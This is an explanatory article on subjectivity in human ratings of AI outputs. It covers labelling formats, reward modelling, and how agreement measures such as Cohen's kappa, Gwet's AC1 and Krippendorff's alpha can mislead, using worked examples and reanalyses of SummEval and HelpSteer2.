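# Subjectivity in Human Ratings of AI Outputs and Its Effect on Label Consistency Across Tasks

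## What annotators judge and how their labels are used

Language models produce text in reply to requests, and their developers rely on human readers to judge how good that text is. These readers, called annotators, rate outputs, compare them or mark errors in them. Each recorded judgement, such as a score, a choice or an error mark, is called a label. Annotators usually judge one named property of a response, such as its helpfulness, factual accuracy or grammar, which researchers call a quality dimension.

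Developers use the labels to train and evaluate models, so in practice the labels define what counts as good output. But annotators often label the same output differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large collections of labelled response pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference.

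### How annotators record a judgement

In the most common format, the annotator reads a request and two responses to it, then picks the better response. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 such pairs, had four annotators judge each pair. They could declare a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. Some projects rule out ties by using a scale with an even number of points. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that developers often reduce these judgments to a choice of winner before training, so much of the detail never reaches the model.

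In other projects, annotators score each response separately. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of responses, and three to five annotators rated each response's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. Researchers can still derive a preference by subtracting one score from the other. Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. But scores and paired choices carry different information. Two excellent responses can both score 5, which shows no preference, while a forced choice between two bad responses still produces a winner. As Lambert points out, the winning response need not be correct, only better than the other.

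In the last common format, annotators judge whether something is wrong, yes or no. *JuICE* (2026), a test set of cultural and linguistic mistakes in model responses, uses an elaborate version of this. Two native speakers read each response separately and highlighted every passage they considered an error, explaining each one and rating its seriousness. Each then confirmed or rejected what the other had found, and an error entered the final set only if every human checker accepted it. This rule produces a clean list but discards any mistake that one native speaker noticed and the other did not consider an error.

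A response with many errors can still win a comparison, so the formats are not interchangeable. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall preference scores with separate error annotations and found that the overall scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The error annotations also had a weakness, because the assertiveness of a text affected how annotators marked its errors.

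### What the labels are for

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on the fact that most people can tell a good answer from a bad one when they see both, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and collect human labels on its responses. They use those labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a single number for quality. The language model then generates many new responses, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

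With paired choices, the usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry rule. If the model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the rule sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Each response gets a single score, which is the same for every annotator.

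People also use labels to compare finished models. On Arena, a public website, users see responses from two anonymous models side by side and vote for one or for a tie. Even if these votes don't change either model, they help determine which one the field regards as better.

The third, newer use of labels is to check whether automatic judges can be trusted. An automatic judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person, at a fraction of the cost. The normal check is to have people label a sample and see how often the judge matches them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, did this with 320 responses labelled by one expert, 100 of which a second expert labelled independently. On one central category, the judge agreed with the first expert at 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1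 is perfect agreement. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.54. The judge therefore did about as well as a second human, but the limited agreement between the experts raises doubts about how consistently people can apply the category.

Human disagreement still matters even though automatic judges have taken over much of the routine work. According to Lambert's account, revised in November 2026, model-written text has largely displaced human writing in the example answers used for training. Academic work finds that preference labels from models perform comparably to human ones, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. People also still supply the reference labels for evaluation. Where they do, their disagreements affect the standard used to judge outputs, even if no person rates the individual outputs.

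### Two answers about a cat

In one MultiPref prompt, a user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants to know what it means. Suppose the user asks for a short explanation and gets two responses. The first explains in two sentences that a cat is in a sealed box with a device that will kill it if a random quantum event occurs, and that until someone looks, quantum theory seems to describe the cat as both alive and dead. The second is a long paragraph that introduces superposition and measurement and explains that Schrödinger was attacking the Copenhagen interpretation, a leading account of what quantum theory implies about the world.

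Suppose two careful annotators check whether every sentence in both responses is grammatical. If the second response contains the words "the cat are", one annotator might miss the error and the other might catch it. The one who caught it can resolve the disagreement by pointing to the verb, because any English grammar book will confirm the mistake, regardless of whether either annotator likes physics.

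The two annotators disagree when asked which response is more helpful. One pictures somebody who wants to follow a conversation at dinner, and picks the brief response. The other picks the technical one, because they think the brief response leaves out the only interesting part, which is why a physicist would invent such an odd story. Both understand the physics and have read both responses closely. The word "short" in the request favours the brief response, but no rule fixes how short the answer should be, or how much understanding a reader would give up to save a minute, so the annotators can't settle the disagreement by pointing to a particular word.

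Zhang and colleagues attributed the disagreement over the original pair to complexity, meaning how much background a response should assume. They found this cause in about a tenth of the divided pairs they examined in each collection. Even annotators who agree completely about the user may interpret a word on the rating form differently. In *Position*, a paper on whether feedback captures real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

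### Objective, subjective and merely difficult

Grammaticality is an objective dimension because a check that does not depend on the annotator can settle a dispute about it. Helpfulness is a subjective dimension because the right answer depends partly on the needs, taste or values of the person judging. Facts also matter, since a response that names the wrong president is of little use to anyone who asked who the president is. Lambert contrasts that question with the choice between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, where no fact decides which is better. The same output can have both kinds of dimension. If a user wants a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, code can check the letters but can't settle whether the poem is charming.

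Researchers define subjectivity in different ways. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, call a task subjective when it has several plausible labels instead of a single valid one. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale. One end covers content that anyone can observe, such as the number of words in a document. The middle covers tasks that guidelines can define well but that still produce borderline cases, such as saying what an image shows. At the other end, annotators have to draw on their own background and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist.

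Subjectivity is different from difficulty. To properly check the claim that Schrödinger meant his cat as an objection to the Copenhagen interpretation, an annotator would have to read his 1935 paper and probably his letters to Einstein. Annotators with five minutes may well guess, and two of them could easily disagree. The claim is still objective, because the documents contain evidence about it that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A subjective judgment can also be easy, as when an annotator chooses the more charming of two goldfish poems, which may take ten seconds and no expertise.

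Confusing the two makes it easy to argue in a circle. If researchers call a dimension objective because annotators agreed on it, they cannot then present higher agreement on objective dimensions as a finding. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of methods for controlling generated text, illustrates how loose the labels are. Two of its authors rated 100 texts and agreed more on sentiment and topic, which the paper calls objective, than on formality and fluency, which it calls subjective. But it is hard to name an independent check that would settle whether a lukewarm sentence has positive sentiment, while fluency overlaps with grammar, which can be checked independently. If "objective" means independently checkable, at least some of these dimensions are arguably mislabeled.

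### Variation and error

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that arise because more than one answer is plausible. The paper argued against researchers' traditional assumption that when two labels on the same item differ, at least one is a mistake. In the broadest sense, label variation covers any difference between labels on the same item, including those caused by annotator error. An annotator error is a label that the annotator would withdraw after a careful second look.

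*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows one way to apply that definition. Four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and said which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still thought their own explanation made sense.

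In one pair, the first sentence put the price of a newspaper insert at perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second claimed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected that reasoning, since the maximum price can't be inferred from a low minimum. Two other annotators still accepted the reasoning, but the study's rule counted the label as an error because the annotator who gave it no longer supported it.

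Across the set, annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Carelessness therefore explained some of the variation, but much of it came from labels that annotators would defend on reflection. The exact figures do not carry over to ordinary data because the team deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and the annotators were judging logical relations between sentences, not the quality of model responses. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view of preference data after reading pairs that had divided annotators, attributing most of the disagreement to individual preference rather than annotator error.

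### From disagreement to model performance

Plank holds that label variation affects every stage of machine learning: data, modeling and evaluation. A more specific argument links those stages through three claims, each of which could be false independently of the others.

The first claim is that annotators agree less on subjective dimensions than on objective ones. This needs empirical evidence, even though the cat example makes it look obvious. Annotators can disagree widely about an objective question that is hard to check, and they can agree almost unanimously on a subjective one if their tastes coincide. Khurana and colleagues note that people reach consensus on severe cases of hate speech, even though judging hate speech is a standard example of a subjective task.

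The second claim is that low agreement limits the quality of the data. If four annotators split evenly over the cat and the dataset records only one winner, half of them will think the label is wrong. The choice of annotators then matters a lot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators whose answers were least consistent, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But Kraus and Kroll would dispute the general claim. In their view, disagreement on a subjective task is information about the people whom the model will serve, and it does not harm a dataset that records the whole spread of answers. The effect of low agreement on quality therefore depends largely on whether the developers reduce the labels to one.

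The third and most ambitious claim is that this limit on the data explains why models do better on some tasks than on others. There is at least a correlation to support it. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each turn of conversation and tested an automatic judge against the most common one. With two-way labels, the judge scored 0.755 where only two of the five annotators chose the winning label and 0.80 where three or four did. The gap is small, and the lower score may be due more to the unreliability of a label that only two annotators chose than to any weakness in the judge.

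A rival explanation for the whole pattern is that some tasks have answers that can be checked independently. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, and developers now train models directly on the results, without using human preferences. This kind of training is powerful, and being able to check answers would also tend to make annotators agree. Models could therefore excel on the tasks where people agree even if the agreement did not cause their success.

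## How agreement is measured and when the figures mislead

How researchers calculate agreement partly determines whether annotators appear to agree more on grammar than on helpfulness. Two common measures can rank these tasks in opposite orders, even when calculated from the same labels. Readers can therefore learn little from a published figure unless they know which measure was used and how many items fell into each category.

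### Two annotators and 100 outputs

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 model outputs and decide, for each one, whether it is grammatical and whether it is helpful. Their answers about grammar look like this:

| Grammatical? | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First annotator: no | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

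Their answers about helpfulness are much more evenly spread:

| Helpful? | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First annotator: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items that both annotators label the same way. Here it is 92% for grammar and 80% for helpfulness. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures for language data, recommends percentage agreement as a baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when one category is much larger than the others.

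The trouble is luck. Two annotators who each approved 94% of the outputs without reading them would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find P_e, researchers assume each annotator labels at random, at their own overall rates of yes and no. For grammar, the chance that both say yes is 0.94 × 0.94 and the chance that both say no is 0.06 × 0.06, so P_e is 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. For helpfulness, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

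### Why the higher agreement gets the lower kappa

Kappa is less than half as high for grammar as for helpfulness because almost all the outputs are grammatical. If the annotators had labelled at random, using each label as often as they actually did, they would have disagreed only about 11 times over grammar, and they disagreed 8 times. For helpfulness they would have disagreed 50 times, and they disagreed 20 times. Kappa is the share of the expected disagreement that the annotators avoided, which is 29% for grammar and 60% for helpfulness.

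When chance alone would produce so little disagreement, a couple of items can change kappa substantially. If the annotators had approved the two outputs they both rejected, they would still agree 92% of the time, but kappa would fall from 0.29 to −0.04. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern, now called the kappa paradox, in 1990.

The low kappa at least partly reflects a real disagreement about which outputs are ungrammatical. Of the six that the first annotator called ungrammatical, the second rejected only two, although both accepted most of the outputs. The 92% agreement is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the outputs are generally clean, but the disagreement over ungrammatical outputs is a concern for anyone training a model to spot bad grammar.

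Researchers interpret high agreement with a low kappa in different ways. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts checked annotations from a language-model pipeline and agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.067. The paper describes the agreement as substantial and attributes the low kappa to the fact that nearly all the labels were "correct". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets a similar case the opposite way. Three language models acting as annotators marked nearly every answer "false" on one category. Their agreement was high, but the paper concludes from the low kappa that they did not agree on which answers to flag. Both interpretations can be right, since annotators can agree about the common label and disagree about the rare one.

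Paired comparisons largely avoid the problem of lopsided labels. If researchers shuffle which response appears first, each position should win about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% when there are no ties. The contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, agreed 72–77% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.44 to 0.54 if chance agreement is 50%. Comparing a kappa for preferences with a kappa for error checks is risky because the labels in an error check are usually much more lopsided.

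### Other definitions of chance

Several recent papers deal with lopsided labels by replacing kappa. One substitute is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which treats all k categories as equally likely:

PABAK = (kP_o − 1) / (k − 1)

PABAK gives 0.84 for grammar and 0.60 for helpfulness. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give in India, uses PABAK because its validators approved nearly all of the translations they checked. But for a fixed number of categories, PABAK is only percentage agreement on a different scale. With two categories, 92% agreement always becomes 0.84, regardless of how often the annotators agreed on the rare label.

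AC1 is a more ambitious substitute. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed it as a more stable alternative to kappa. It keeps kappa's main formula but calculates chance agreement differently:

P_e = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ π_k(1 − π_k)

K is the number of categories, and π_k is the share of all labels in category k. AC1 is based on the assumption that annotators guess only on items that are hard to judge, so most of their agreement on easy items isn't luck. With two categories, P_e is highest, at 0.5, when the labels are evenly split, and it falls as one category becomes more common. For grammar, P_e is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91. For helpfulness, P_e is 0.5, so AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa.

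According to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, Gwet objects that kappa's term for chance agreement can reach 1 when it should never exceed 0.5. Two people who choose between two labels by tossing coins will agree half the time, and on this view guessing should never count for more than that. Defenders of kappa can reply that annotators often know that most outputs are fine, so those who stop paying attention will keep clicking "yes" and agree with each other more than half the time.

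AC1 can be high even when annotators agree only by chance. If two annotators each approved a random 94% of the outputs, their expected kappa would be 0 but their expected AC1 would be about 0.87, only slightly below the 0.91 for grammar. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, therefore go too far when they suggest that researchers should always use AC1.

Zec and colleagues' own example has the same weakness. Three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84.2% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.042, with a 95% interval covering the whole range from −1 to 1. AC1 was 0.881, which can exceed 84.2% because AC1 counts agreement pair by pair. One evaluator never chose "community". The other two chose it four and six times, and the totals imply that they both chose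 it for only one trial. The evaluators therefore had almost no shared view of which trials had randomised communities, and the AC1 of 0.881 does not show this.

### Rating scales and larger groups of annotators

Cohen's kappa suits unordered categories and two annotators who both label every item. On a scale from 1 to 5, it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as no better than one between 1 and 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa fixes this by squaring the gap between the scores:

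κ_w = 1 − (mean squared gap between the annotators' scores) / (mean squared gap under random pairing)

A gap of one point counts as 1, a gap of two points as 4, and a gap of four points as 16. The chance assumption is the same as in ordinary kappa because the random pairing keeps each annotator's own distribution of scores.

Labelling projects often have more than two annotators, and few of those annotators see every item. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this. It works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with either categories or scales:

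α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For categorical labels, a disagreement counts as 1 and a match as 0. For numerical scores, researchers usually square the difference between the two scores, as in weighted kappa.

Alpha pools the labels and so treats annotators as interchangeable, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rates. For two annotators with no missing labels, the two measures are only approximately equivalent, although James describes them as mathematically equivalent. In the grammar example, alpha is 0.294 and kappa is 0.291, and they can differ more when one annotator is much stricter than the other. Alpha is about as low as kappa in this example, although James rates it as less sensitive to uneven categories.

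| Measure | Suitable data | Assumption about chance | Grammar | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Categories | None | 92% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two fixed annotators | Random labels at each annotator's own rates | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Ordered scales, two fixed annotators | Same as Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or scales, any number of annotators, missing labels | Random draws from one pool of labels | 0.29 | 0.60 |
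| PABAK | Categories | All categories equally likely | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories (a weighted version, AC2, covers scales), two or more annotators | Guessing only on hard items | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Researchers often choose the wrong agreement measure or don't report one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers related to AI agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Another 11 used a coefficient that did not fit their design. Some of these ignored the order of a rating scale, and others measured "agreement" between repeated runs of a single model. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate such failures, so the proportions don't carry over to the whole field.

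### When nearly every output scores at the top

The kappa paradox also affects rating scales. Current models write fluent prose, so annotators who score grammar or fluency from 1 to 5 may give almost all 4s and 5s. Chance agreement is then high, and kappa depends on a handful of lower scores. This may partly explain HelpSteer2's low agreement figure for coherence.

In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) asked three native English speakers to rate test sentences written with help from Google's Gemini. The raters scored the sentences for grammar, fluency and adequacy (whether the meaning was clear and logical), and the average scores ranged from 4.46 to 4.63 out of 5. Ma and Miyao argued that kappa and the other usual coefficients need more variation than this to be meaningful. They instead reported how often two raters' scores were within one point of each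 other, which averaged 98.2%.

This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out whether the sentences were good enough to use. Consistently high scores from three people suggest that they were. But 98.2% is very weak evidence of agreement. The grammar scores had a mean of 4.63 and a standard deviation of 0.49, which is close to what a mix of 63% fives and 37% fours would produce. People who gave fours and fives at random would always be within one point of each other.

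The separate agreement figures are 99.8% for grammar, 97.7% for fluency and 97.2% for adequacy. Differences in average score could alone explain this order, because the averages fall in the same order and scores closer to the top of the scale leave less room for a gap of two points. The figures therefore don't necessarily show that people agree more on objective qualities.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports several agreement measures for the same ratings, so readers can see what the looser ones leave out. Two tax-law experts scored a language model's summaries of 28 legal issues from 1 to 5. For the form of the summary, their scores were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. AC2, the weighted version of AC1, was 0.98, but quadratic-weighted kappa was −0.11.

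The averages are precise enough to show that one expert gave four 4s, the other gave two, and every other score was a 5. The two experts never gave a 4 to the same summary. On another quality, the appropriateness of the legal language, the second expert marked down every issue that the first did, and kappa was 0.74. The within-one-point figure was 100% for both qualities, and AC2 was 0.98 for one and 0.99 for the other, so neither measure shows this difference in agreement.

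The paper prefers AC2 and dismisses kappa as unstable when scores are this concentrated. That objection is reasonable, because six 4s are too few to show that the experts really disagree about form. But an AC2 of 0.98 could easily give the impression that the experts agree about which summaries have better form, and six 4s are too few to show that either.

### The dispute over thresholds

The most popular rule for deciding when agreement is good enough comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, which called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary. Some researchers treat 0.60 as the standard for strong agreement, while others insist on 0.80. Klaus Krippendorff recommended an alpha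 of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

Caban calls using the Landis–Koch scale to approve AI judges a "category error", since the scale was meant for human raters in behavioural science. But Caban also proposes new cut-offs for alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and bias scoring, and 0.80 when scores are used to decide whether a model can be deployed. Caban acknowledges that the 0.70 and 0.80 cut-offs go beyond the existing literature.

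Researchers still have reason to set a minimum level of agreement in advance. Without one, they can describe almost any result as good, and Caban found a paper that called an alpha of 0.585 "decent". A minimum can also limit what researchers conclude from their own work. When Caban and three language models independently judged whether each of the 55 papers had misused or omitted agreement measures, their alpha was 0.549, below Caban's own minimum. Caban therefore gave the misuse rate as a range, from about 61% to 84%, and based the argument on the simpler count of papers with no chance-corrected figure, where alpha was 0.834.

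The main objection to a fixed bar is that it ignores both the choice of coefficient and the spread of the labels. The grammar labels fail all these thresholds on kappa but pass them all on AC1. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* reports a real case in which the same decisions gave a kappa of 0.630 and an AC1 of 0.885. On the Landis–Koch scale, the first value is "substantial" agreement and the second is "almost perfect". A radiology methods review, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warns that the scale is inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values. *RupeeBias* nevertheless applied the scale to PABAK.

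Thresholds are even harder to defend for subjective dimensions. Caban argues that when agreement falls short, researchers should keep the threshold and accept that they have not defined the property well enough. That makes sense for a factual check, but low agreement on helpfulness may accurately reflect that people want different things, and a tighter definition may only specify whose taste annotators should adopt. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a research manual, suggests a threshold of about 0.8 when definitions leave no room for judgment and mistakes have serious consequences, but accepts values as low as 0.4 when the underlying truth is uncertain.

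No agreement threshold can establish that labels are valid. As James points out, annotators can agree because the guidelines are biased or too simple. If the guidelines defined longer answers as more helpful, agreement on helpfulness would probably rise, but the labels would be worse.

### What a report should include

James recommends that researchers publish confidence intervals, the frequency of each label and some measure of how the labels vary, along with the agreement coefficient. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) follows part of this advice by reporting alpha, pairwise kappa and exact agreement together, because alpha and kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa for its deliberately lopsided validation sets. All three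 can be very high even if annotators never agree on the rare label.

For rating scales, Caban suggests reporting both alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators that ignores the order of the scores. If Fleiss' kappa is clearly lower than alpha, many disagreements are probably only one point apart. It also helps to say whether a figure describes single labels or averages over several annotators, since averages are more reliable.

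In the grammar and helpfulness example, with 100 items, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.65 for the grammar kappa of 0.29 and 0.44 to 0.76 for the helpfulness kappa of 0.60. Because the intervals overlap, it would be rash to conclude that annotators are better at distinguishing helpful outputs than grammatical ones.

The table of counts is often the most useful thing to publish, because readers can use it to calculate any of these coefficients and see how often the annotators agreed on a rare label. For two annotators, the table has four numbers for a yes-or-no question and 25 for a five-point scale, few enough to fit in an appendix.

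## How agreement differs between qualities and between tasks

Annotators usually agree more on objective qualities than on subjective ones, but the size of the gap varies a lot, and two well-known datasets appear to contradict the pattern. The fairest tests have the same people judge several qualities of the same outputs, so that only the quality being judged changes. Comparisons between tasks are harder to trust because different tasks usually have different annotators and often use different agreement coefficients.

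### Two panels and 1,600 summaries

One of the best tests of how agreement differs between qualities uses *SummEval* (2020), a collection of 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, each of which summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A summary is consistent if the article supports everything in it, and coherent if its sentences form an organised whole. Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting. A summary is relevant if it keeps the important content and leaves out the rest. Consistency is objective, because anyone can settle a dispute by checking the article. Relevance is largely subjective, because readers want different things from a summary.

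Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed these scores by estimating the reliability of a single annotator, which is the correlation between one annotator's scores and another's from the same panel. A value of 0.90 means that about 90% of the variation in one annotator's scores reflects differences between summaries that another annotator would also see. The last column below gives the correlation between the two panels' average scores.

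| Quality | Reliability of one expert | Reliability of one crowdworker | Correlation between the panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Coherence | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The experts' agreement figures follow the expected order, with consistency, the easiest quality to check, at the top. This does not seem to be because consistency scores were more spread out. The systems' average scores ranged from 2.3 to 4.2 for coherence and from 3.3 to 5.0 for consistency, so they varied at least as much for coherence.

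The experts did not work independently. After a first round, they reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. They could see the others' scores, and the organisers encouraged them to discuss contested examples. Their overall Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 before this review, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and 0.71 after it. Narayanan's figures describe the revised scores.

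The review probably widened the gap in agreement between consistency and relevance. An expert who missed an invented fact will usually change their rating when a colleague points to the article, but one who thinks the summary picked the wrong details has no such reason to. Consistency is in one sense objective because the article can settle disagreements about it, and this also means that 0.90 overstates how closely two experts would agree if they rated independently.

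### Reliable scores that measure something else

The crowdworkers' figures are almost identical for all four qualities, so at first sight they agreed about facts no more than about importance. They did agree with one another, and averaging their scores makes the panel look very good. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k annotators:

R_k = kR_1 / (1 + (k − 1)R_1)

R_1 is the reliability of one annotator's ratings. For relevance, the average of five crowdworkers' ratings has a reliability of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the average of three experts' ratings. A researcher who considered only the reliability of these averages would choose the crowdworkers.

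Yet the two panels' averages barely correlate, so they cannot both be good measures of the same four qualities. Narayanan split the variation in each panel's scores to find out what the panel was responding to. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. The article being summarized accounted for 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's scores. The crowdworkers were therefore reacting consistently to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. It might have been the topic, but the cause is unknown.

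Narayanan cautions that this does not prove either panel right. The experts' consistency scores are much more believable, though. Several of the systems only copied sentences from the article, which makes factual errors unlikely, and the experts gave those systems averages close to 5. They gave the two weakest systems averages of 3.3 and 3.4. A panel that scores both groups about the same on consistency is probably not measuring consistency.

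The ratings can therefore be reliable without being valid, meaning that annotators agree but their scores do not measure the intended property. The crowd's results are also weaker evidence against a gap between objective and subjective dimensions, because the crowdworkers may not have been judging four different things. *SummEval* suggested that their overall impression of a summary had influenced every score. Narayanan found some support for this, as the average correlation between qualities was 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the experts. But the effect was far too small to explain why the panels diverged.

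### Why coherence came last in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) appears to offer a stronger counterexample. About 1,000 annotators scored chatbot responses on five qualities, using a five-point scale from 0 to 4. Agreement on coherence (clear and consistent expression) started far below agreement on helpfulness and stayed below it. The three middle columns give quadratic-weighted kappa.

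| Quality | Initial collection | After improvements | Final dataset | Standard deviation of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |

Much of the gap in agreement probably comes from the lack of incoherent responses. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, and kappa is lower when scores cluster like this. If individual annotators' scores had the same standard deviations as the final scores, randomly paired scores would have a mean squared difference of about 0.84 for coherence and 3.2 for helpfulness. Annotators with a mean squared difference of 0.5 on both qualities would then have a kappa of 0.41 for coherence and 0.85 for helpfulness.

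Across all five qualities, kappa in the final dataset rises almost perfectly in line with the spread of the scores. Low agreement may itself cause some of the narrow spread, because averaging the scores of people who disagree pulls the results towards the middle. Still, the table gives little reason to think that coherence is more subjective than helpfulness. The responses came from models that are now long outdated, and Wang, Dong and colleagues had concluded that coherence was no longer a challenge for the stronger ones. Annotators who scored current models would have even fewer bad responses to agree about.

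The near tie in agreement between correctness and helpfulness is just as hard to interpret. Correctness is more objective, so it should have had clearly higher agreement. But the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94, so annotators were mostly giving a response the same score for both qualities. They may have judged helpfulness by accuracy, or based both scores on a general impression.

Part of the early disagreement came from unclear instructions. Annotators did not know, for example, whether to consider earlier turns in the conversation when rating coherence, or how to rate helpfulness when the user's request was unclear. Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified these cases with the company that supplied the annotators, and kappa for coherence rose from 0.169 to 0.387.

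The increase in kappa cannot be attributed to clearer guidelines alone, because several other things changed at the same time. The team collected up to five scores for each response but kept only the three that agreed most. The supplier removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest and had at least two people review each annotation. These steps raise kappa even if no annotator understands the question any better.

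The last step shows most clearly the effect of selecting samples by helpfulness scores. The team removed about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Kappa then rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but by only 0.011 for complexity and 0.012 for verbosity.

The team and its supplier eventually excluded about half of all the annotations. The final agreement of 0.791 fairly describes the dataset that developers can download, but the initial 0.465 is a much better indication of how far people agree about helpfulness.

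### How objective grammar is

Raters can check clear mistakes such as "the cat are" against a grammar book. In less clear cases, linguists decide whether a sentence is grammatical largely by asking whether speakers find it acceptable, so the check itself depends on people's judgments.

Linguists have often relied on their own intuitions to judge whether a sentence is acceptable. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) tested whether formal experiments would give the same results. They randomly sampled 296 sentence types from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal, and collected judgements from 936 people. Participants used a rating scale, a forced choice between sentences, or magnitude estimation, in which they scored each sentence relative to a reference sentence. The results matched the linguists'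 published judgements about 95% of the time, with a margin of five percentage points.

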